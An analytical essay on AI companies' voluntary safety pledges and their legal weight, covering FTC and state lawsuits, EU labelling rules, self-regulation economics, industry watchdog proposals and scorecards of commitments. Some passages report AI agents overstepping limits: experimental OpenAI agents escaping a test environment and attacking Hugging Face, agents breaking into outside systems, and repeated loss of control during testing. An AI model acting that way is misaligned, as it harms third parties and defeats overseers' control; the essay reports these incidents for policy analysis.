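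IntelliVision settled without paying anything, and the FTC approved the final order 5-0 in January 2025. The company may not misrepresent its software's accuracy or bias, and it needs competent and reliable testing to support any claim it makes about either. Each future violation could cost the company up to $51,744.

The case was strong because IntelliVision had used the word "zero" and a public agency had measured the software. If the company had said only that it was "committed to fairness", it would probably have been safe from FTC action. An AI developer that advertised an aligned model would fall somewhere between these two cases. The FTC could ask for the tests behind the claim, but experts disagree about which tests would be good enough.

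### The EU's ban on unsupported labels

Vague claims usually have an advantage over specific ones, but EU lawmakers have reversed this for environmental claims. Under Directive 2024/825, a company may not use a generic claim such as "eco-friendly" unless it can show recognized excellent environmental performance, for example by meeting the standard for the EU's official ecolabel. The directive also lists "climate friendly packaging" as generic. A company can still make a specific claim if it is true, such as the directive's example that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources.

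The directive also bars sustainability labels that have neither a certification scheme nor a public authority behind them. These bans have applied since 27 September 2026, and national authorities do not have to prove that a banned label misled anyone. A certification scheme needs an independent monitor and a way to withdraw the label, so even a forester with excellent practices can no longer print a leaf label of their own design on the packaging. The ban is hard on honest small producers, who may have to pay for certification.

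The bans cover labels with an environmental or social message and generic claims about the environment, but not ordinary sentences about ethics. A company can still write "we treat our suppliers fairly" without certification. The directive's examples of social characteristics include working conditions, human rights, equal treatment and animal welfare. A "bias-free AI" badge might therefore count as a social label because it concerns equal treatment. An "aligned AI" badge probably would not, since a system can do what its developers intend and still harm other people.

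Older EU law bans companies from displaying a trust mark without authorization and from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. A company that advertises its adherence to a code can also be liable for breaking it, but only if the commitment is "firm and is capable of being verified" and not merely aspirational. Like the American doctrine of puffery, this gives companies a reason to prefer vague commitments.

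In 2023, the European Commission proposed going further. Its Green Claims Directive would have required most companies to have scientific evidence for their explicit environmental claims and get an independent verifier's approval before using them. In June 2025, with negotiations nearly finished, the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, objecting to amendments that would have extended the rules to very small businesses. Conservative members of the European Parliament had also called for withdrawal, and Italy dropped its support. The final negotiating session did not take place, and the proposal has not become law. For now, a company can make a specific green claim without prior approval, but may have to defend it later.

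### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

One day after technology leaders signed the White House accord, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that the inquiry began in the summer. By then, both companies had disclosed cases in which their AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

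On 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand for documents. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare what the companies said about safety with what they did.

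The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the FTC would not name them. Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. By early December the FTC had not announced charges against either company.

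The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An unfairness case does not require a false statement, so a developer that promised nothing could still face one. The agency's choice of targets may be partly political. Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs President Trump's task force on advanced AI.

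### Lawsuits over safety claims

On the day the FTC sent its demands, seven states filed separate suits against OpenAI, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) counts at least eight suits in all. Most of the allegations concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially teenagers. The states also say that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI responded that it had built child protections into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The states will probably need to show that OpenAI made a more definite claim than "adequate" testing, because OpenAI could defend that word as a matter of opinion.

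California's suit against OpenAI is a more direct test of a safety commitment. It concerns an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of the company's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

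According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies. Its evidence includes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of only later, from Hugging Face. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

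OpenAI could argue that statements about its research labs did not affect anyone's decision to use ChatGPT, or that they were part of a public debate about AI. The Nike ruling will help the state rebut the second argument, because OpenAI was describing its own operations. The first argument may be harder to rebut, because the agents that escaped were running on models OpenAI had not released.

Bonta, who now accuses OpenAI of prioritizing growth, had obtained a safety commitment from the company a year earlier, during its restructuring. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that the concessions he won would ensure "safety will be prioritized".

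Unlike the FTC, California can seek penalties for a first offense. Its Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading message separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

Four nonprofit groups have used the same law in almost the opposite way. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of building systems that the companies cannot control. They quote the companies' own warnings as evidence, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze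 new models* (2026) reports that the groups want the court to halt further development.

The groups must first show that they have lost money or property, a requirement California added after the Nike case. If they succeed, AI companies will have a reason to say less about the dangers of their products, and lawyers could advise them against both precise assurances and frank warnings.

### State laws on safety frameworks

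California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these commitments binding. It applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. One such risk is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, how they manage them or whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

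SB 53 does not require the state to show that a statement affected any consumer's choice, so claims about unreleased models are easier to challenge. The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI nevertheless cites only the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, though an unfair competition claim can rest on violations of other statutes.

The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a framework. Even if detection were certain, a single penalty of that size would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million. Each developer also writes its own framework, which must cover certain subjects, such as how the developer protects its models from theft, but the developer largely decides how strict to be. It can loosen the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within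 30 days.

An early dispute under SB 53 depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune, that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. California does not seem to have acted on the accusation.

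New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places similar duties on developers of the same size. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits will begin in 2028. Until then, the states will learn of most breaches from developers, whistleblowers or victims such as Hugging Face.

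## Voluntary labels as a substitute for regulation

An industry that faces new laws can try to make them unnecessary, or at least look unnecessary. Labels and pledges are one way to do this, and they can work even when the firms are honest about what they are doing.

### Doing just enough to prevent a law

Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people do it only if they expect the law to be worth more than the campaign. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) models how firms can take advantage of this by voluntarily improving until a law would add too little to be worth campaigning for.

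Suppose a pollution law would bring the public benefits of 100, and a successful campaign for it would cost 30. If the firms do nothing, a campaign leaves the public 70 better off, so it goes ahead. If the firms voluntarily provide benefits of 71, the law would add only 29, which is less than the campaign would cost. The law might have cost the firms 60, while the voluntary cuts cost them 35 because they can skip the most expensive ones.

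In this example, the public gets 71 instead of 70 and the firms save 25. Economists call a change that helps some people and hurts nobody a Pareto improvement, and Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation is one. But the firms offer less as campaigning gets more costly. If a campaign would cost 90, they need to provide only 11.

The public is better off only if it knows what the firms are doing. If the firms advertise benefits of 71 but deliver 20, campaigners who believe them will not campaign, and the public will be 50 worse off than if it had campaigned. The firms could also deliver 71 until the campaigners have disbanded and then cut back, whereas a law stays in force until someone repeals it. Ethical labels are open to both problems because buyers cannot check them.

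As evidence for their model, Maxwell and colleagues report that American firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership in conservation groups rose. They treat the rise in membership as a sign that regulation was more likely, but it could also be a sign that the firms' customers and employees cared more about pollution.

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that relatively modest voluntary programs dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which gives a trade association a good reason to get every company to sign.

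Firms may also want weak laws so that they can look good by comparison. In a model by de Bettignies and Robinson, firms employ people who care about social problems and profit from letting them fix some of those problems. A firm can therefore profit by lobbying for bad rules and then behaving better than they require. Society may gain or lose overall, depending on how much it costs to capture regulators.

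### The online privacy law that Congress did not pass

In 1998 the FTC surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that only 14% of the commercial sites told visitors anything about how they used personal data. It asked Congress for a law to protect children's data, and Congress passed one within months. For adults, the FTC gave the industry until the end of the year to show that self-regulation could work, and said it would otherwise support legislation.

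Companies responded quickly. About 50 companies and trade groups formed the Online Privacy Alliance, which promoted privacy policies and seals. The Better Business Bureau launched its privacy seal in March 1999, and IBM announced that it would stop advertising on sites that had no privacy policy. In a survey that spring, Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found that 66% of sites disclosed something about privacy, but only about 10% covered all four practices the FTC wanted: telling visitors what the site collected, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping it secure.

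The FTC told Congress in July 1999 that a general privacy law was "not appropriate at this time". Ten months later, its commissioners voted 3–2 to ask for one. The FTC's 2000 survey had found that 88% of sites now disclosed something about privacy, but only 20% covered all four practices (notice, choice, access and security) even partly. Privacy seals appeared on 45% of the busiest sites but only 8% of a random sample.

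These surveys used different samples, but the pattern fits the model. Sites quickly posted statements, which were easy to produce and visible, but were much slower to give visitors any control over their data.

Congress did not pass the law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the request and promised to enforce existing laws more vigorously. The seals were probably not the main reason, since the FTC had asked for a law despite them. A new administration had taken office, and after the attacks of 11 September Congress was more interested in surveillance than in privacy. But the industry's efforts had helped to delay the FTC's request until a few months before a presidential election, and that delay may have been enough to prevent the law from passing.

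California eventually passed a general privacy law after Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, spent about $3 million on a campaign to put a privacy measure on the state's 2018 ballot. Legislators passed the law in about a week in return for his withdrawing the measure.

### Industry programs inside a children's privacy law

The law that Congress did pass, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. It also lets an industry group ask the FTC to approve its self-regulatory guidelines as a "safe harbor", and a company that follows the approved guidelines counts as complying with the law. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's own rule, and the group must check its members and discipline those that fall short. Since 2013, the group has also had to review every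 member at least once a year and report to the FTC.

The FTC approved seven such programs, including one run by TRUSTe. Like other seal companies, they depend on members' fees. In 2017 TRUSTe paid New York $100,000 to settle claims that it had not properly checked children's websites for tracking software. "Won't Somebody Think of the Children?" (Irwin Reyes and colleagues, 2018) tested 5,855 free children's apps and found no clear sign that those certified by these programs protected privacy better than other apps.

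Since it began approving programs in 2001, the FTC has removed one operator, Aristotle International. In 2021, FTC staff warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members sufficiently and that they planned to recommend withdrawing its approval. Aristotle left the program before the FTC could vote, and the agency took it off the list in August. Under changes the FTC made in 2025, programs must also publish lists of their members.

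These programs have a mediocre record, but members that left Aristotle's program still had to obey the law, whereas a website that dropped an ordinary privacy seal had no further obligations.

### How incumbents can shape a standard

Established firms can also accept a rule and try to influence what it requires. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that regulators run it mainly for the industry's benefit. This happens partly because each firm has more at stake than any member of the public. Suppose a rule costs 10 million people $6 each and gives five firms $10 million each. The public loses $60 million and the firms gain $50 million, but nobody has much reason to spend a week at committee meetings to save $6.

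Firms that can afford to send experts to standards meetings for years have more say in the text. OpenAI, for example, says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it takes part in the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI.

Compliance costs can favor incumbents even if the standard is good. A $5 million audit costs 0.01% of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, and 10% for one with $50 million. Economists call doing this on purpose "raising rivals' costs", and Innes and Sam (2008) list it among the reasons a firm might voluntarily cut pollution. A firm that has already cleaned up may welcome a strict law that its competitors cannot afford to obey.

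Control of expertise may matter most in AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that the people able to test the most advanced systems increasingly work for the companies that build them. Outsiders need a company's permission to access its systems, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* adds that AI companies have often paid the reviewers who assess them, and have hired away the reviewers' staff with better pay.

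None of this proves that anyone has captured a regulator. Regulators need the industry's help to write workable rules, and a committee without industry engineers would probably write bad ones. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for evidence that a rule or its enforcement moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry worked to cause this. A seat on a committee shows neither. Better evidence would be a committee that drops a test after a large member fails it, or a regulator that punishes small firms for things it lets large ones do.

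*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the major AI companies discussed the government's testing process with officials at an August meeting. If the rules stay private, a small developer cannot tell whether they favor the companies that attended.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The best example of effective self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in March 1979. As Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the utilities, so each had reason to worry about the worst-run utility.

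Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends about two weeks inspecting each plant. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5 and reveals the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad rating is embarrassing. A bad rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer, which requires them to belong to INPO, considers the ratings when setting premiums.

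The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator, can also close a plant. Rees describes how INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the commission shut it down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that their managers were still not dealing with the problem, and the top executives left.

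Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. This decline was not all due to INPO, because the commission tightened its rules in the same period and utilities had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Both bodies also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid.

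As with the early nuclear utilities, the public could blame all AI developers for one company's disaster. But those utilities were mostly regional monopolies that lost nothing by showing each other how they worked. AI companies compete for the same customers and engineers, so they have more to lose by letting a rival's staff inspect them, and something to gain when a rival fails.

### What FINRA has that a pledge lacks

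The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. With few exceptions, the law requires firms that sell securities to the public to join it. FINRA inspects its members, publishes brokers' disciplinary records, and can fine members or ban people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, because the court doubted that the Constitution allows a private body to use such power alone.

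Despite these powers, critics have accused FINRA of favoring the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites FINRA's former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly. Kahn also describes a study of FINRA's power to label risky firms as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which is not neutral because it advises law firms that sue over securities, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, but FINRA gave it to no firms in the first year.

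### Three plans for overseeing AI

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a stronger government body instead of an industry one. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, before releasing them. They would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. However, CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

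In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary named after OpenAI's document, Khan (2026) warns that Congress could abolish the state rules before CAISI can replace them. She also compares the audits to a "tollbooth" for startups, and says that whether they protect incumbents depends on who has to pay and at what size. OpenAI's document settles neither. Anthropic's own plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release.

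In an essay on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI watchdog modeled on FINRA. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Passing could later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The industry would fund the watchdog, but most of its board would be independent.

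The heads of Microsoft, Block and Box supported the idea, as Kahn reports, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's adviser on AI and usually opposed regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of the most advanced AI. His is an argument for pre-empting regulation, but it does not show that Hassabis had the same reason. Hassabis's plan would eventually give the new body more power than OpenAI wanted to give CAISI. The administration considered a similar plan that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

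OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies now planned to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order had not won enough support inside the administration. The new body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided.

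| Arrangement | Do firms have to take part? | What happens to a firm that fails? | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed pledge | No | Bad press | Usually none |
| INPO | In practice, to get insurance | Pressure from other operators and higher premiums | A regulator can close the plant |
| FINRA | Yes, by law | Fines, suspension or expulsion | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties |
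| OpenAI's June plan | Yes, for the most capable models | It can still release the model, but must publish the findings and its response | A government body does the testing |
| Hassabis's July plan | Not at first | Nothing at first; later, no US sales | Oversight by the US government |
| The companies' September plan | No law would require it | Undecided | None |

The founders of the September plan modeled it on FINRA, but without oversight from the SEC or a substitute, it most resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years, when that program had a detailed code but no explicit penalties.

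It is harder to say whether the companies are trying to prevent a law. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), so they had little to fear from a new federal law that month. If a federal law were the only threat, the model would predict that they would do very little. They may have been worried about laws from the states or a future Congress, or about their own systems. OpenAI was also supporting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

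Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He competes with them, and no standard yet existed that anyone could examine for bias. But his question about who would write the rules is fair, since the reported plan came from three of the companies the body would judge.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that only funds from outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as "safe", while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment and independent institutions carry out the tests. The companies would also have to commit money and access for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. This goes further than an independent majority on the board, because board members' loyalties can change.

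Other critics doubt that an industry body could work. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told the trade publication CIO that "self-regulation is not viable" because of conflicts of interest. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) worries more about political control and prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that answers to the White House.

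### When voluntary practice leads to law

Supporters of voluntary standards often see them as a first draft of the law. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute takes this view in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which says the institute does not want to impose requirements on developers but hopes to help them work out good practices that could later inform formal standards. This has some precedent. Leading AI developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily before California required them, and most states turned much of the Student Privacy Pledge into law.

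The argument is persuasive when nobody yet knows what a good rule would require. A legislature that had fixed the details of AI testing in 2023 would have had to rewrite them by now. But the trial period may never end, as with online privacy. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but told reporters that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. After the White House accord, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argued that voluntary rules would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind them. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was more positive about self-regulation but thought the accord left questions unanswered.

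Hassabis's plan includes a transition to formal rules but sets no date for it. SiliconANGLE quotes him as writing that once the tests were "effective and robust, formalisation could quickly follow". Experts could disagree for years about whether a test is robust, and companies that did not want to be bound would have good reason to prolong the argument. An enforceable deadline would make this harder. When the FTC set a deadline for online privacy in 1998, companies acted within months, but the agency had no power to impose the law it was threatening, and Congress never passed it.

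## What AI companies pledged and what they did

The first large set of AI safety pledges was openly a stopgap. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and said they intended to keep them until laws on the same subjects took effect. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

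- have staff and outsiders attack their systems to look for dangers, which the industry calls red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognize AI-made sound and pictures, for example with watermarks
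- report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer

Both versions of the pledge left some models out. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, so a company could launch one slightly weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, without having promised anything about it. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best, so it still left out smaller and cheaper ones. The White House also created no way to monitor whether the companies kept their word.

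### Scoring the 16 signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. They turned each of 30 short passages from the commitments into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own documents showed it had done what the passage described.

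Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors. They call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at the same overall rate would have agreed about half the time. They blame many of the disagreements on vague commitments, such as a promise to "protect children".

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

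The average score was 53%. The paper's abstract gives 54%, and the company scores printed in the text average 52.5%, probably because Adobe's score is misprinted. Adobe is listed at 36.7%, just above Cohere at 43.4%, although the list otherwise runs from high to low. If Adobe scored 50%, the average would be 53.3%, the figure given in the results.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right. There were three points available per company, and none of the five companies that scored anything got all three, so the average could not have been above 21%.)

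The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. The first group had two more months to publish something, but that hardly explains the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that its members already worked in ways that suited the commitments. If so, the pattern is the opposite of that in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which attracted the dirtier firms. But nobody scored companies that had not signed, so these scores cannot be used to compare signatories with other AI developers.

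### What a zero means

A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no good public evidence, whether it had failed to act or had not disclosed what it did. If two companies guarded their model weights equally well but only one described how, only that one would get the points.

This is a little harsh, because only the commitment on public reporting promised that companies would publish anything. A company might have good reasons to stay silent about the others. A detailed account of its security could help a thief, and the company might have shared information with a government in confidence.

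Wang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the companies made their promises in public, partly to earn the public's trust, and that each company controls its own score by choosing what to publish. They also point out that for each question about model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have safely said more.

The 17% figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not tell whether most companies were protecting their weights, but weak evidence that the protection was poor.

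Some scores are too generous because the researchers credited what companies said without inspecting what they did. The average score for watermarks and similar methods was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly passed by default. Companies that did make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

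The companies judged their own progress even more generously in their reports. Salesforce counted its bug bounty program towards the commitment on outside reporting, but did not say whether the program covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing facts about its models as sharing information, although the researchers had already credited that publication under public reporting.

The scores also cannot show what the pledge changed. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they would presumably have done that without the pledge, to sell the models. None met the criterion on helping citizens understand the technology. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and reporting to the public, which broadly matches the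 scores.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed in Washington. The others included France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung, China's Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI.

These commitments went further than the American ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models from posing them. If it could not, it promised as a last resort not to develop or release the model. However, each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether a model had reached them.

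It was easier to check whether companies had met the deadline. In March 2025 the independent evaluator METR listed twelve companies that had published such policies, ten of them among the original 16. xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit, which it promised to revise within three months. It missed that date too and published the finished version in August.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document about the model some three weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google had called the March release experimental and said it was meeting its commitments. The lawmakers' complaint was reasonable, since hundreds of thousands of people may use an "experimental" model, but the Seoul text did not say whether the promise covered such releases.

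### A report card from a campaign group

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, grades companies on their safety practices, including many they never made promises about. The December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index covered eight companies. The institute's staff used public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and the handling of whistleblowers. Eight outside experts then graded the companies.

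Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba got a D-. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people.

Experts can give a low grade to an impressive document that commits the company to nothing, which is hard to do with yes-or-no scoring. But other experts might grade differently, and the institute's choice of questions reflects its own concerns. Companies can use the questionnaire to explain things they have not published, though nobody verifies their answers.

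OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had the top three scores in the White House study. They may be more careful than their competitors, or they may just document more of what they do. Both methods give credit for documentation, so the matching results don't show which explanation is right.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the industry's most demanding pledges in the safety policy it published in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, whatever other companies did.

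Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, it said that tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, that governments had done less than it hoped, and that the policy's strictest security requirements were probably beyond any company acting alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

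That last argument has some force, because a pause by one company might change only who builds the dangerous system. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A promise to pause alone matters only if competitors keep going, so Anthropic was dropping the promise in the situation it was meant to cover. In its defense, Anthropic says it had expected rivals and lawmakers to follow its example. To some extent they did. OpenAI and Google published similar policies within months, and California later required them.

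The promise had also become much more expensive to keep. In 2023 Anthropic had little revenue to lose by falling behind OpenAI. Its sales were now running at about $14 billion a year, and earlier that month it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Like Google with its AI principles, Anthropic withdrew the promise before anyone could show that the company had broken it.

Money does not fully explain what Anthropic did that week, because it dropped one promise but kept another that lost it the Pentagon as a customer. On the day it changed the policy, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it until Friday to drop its limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon banned its products. The military limits may have been easier to keep because keeping them meant giving up one customer, whereas a pause could have meant losing its place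 in the industry.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outsiders review some of these reports. The company still says it would delay development, but only if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy is easier for outsiders to check than the old one, since anyone can see whether a report has appeared on time, but it restrains Anthropic less. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he welcomed the openness but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without ever triggering a warning.

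The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed, contain a similar last resort. Anthropic could say it still follows them because it decides which risks are intolerable, but a reader in 2024 would probably have expected more.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included computer scientist Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker and Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

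Some signatories were safety researchers, while others want AI to develop faster and may simply dislike Anthropic's warnings. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic. But Anthropic published both the old promise and the new policy, so readers can judge the charge of inconsistency without having to trust the people who make it.

The statement also does not show that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. A year earlier, Tegmark's own institute had given Anthropic a C+, the joint highest grade, and a C+ is compatible with thinking that no AI company is safe.

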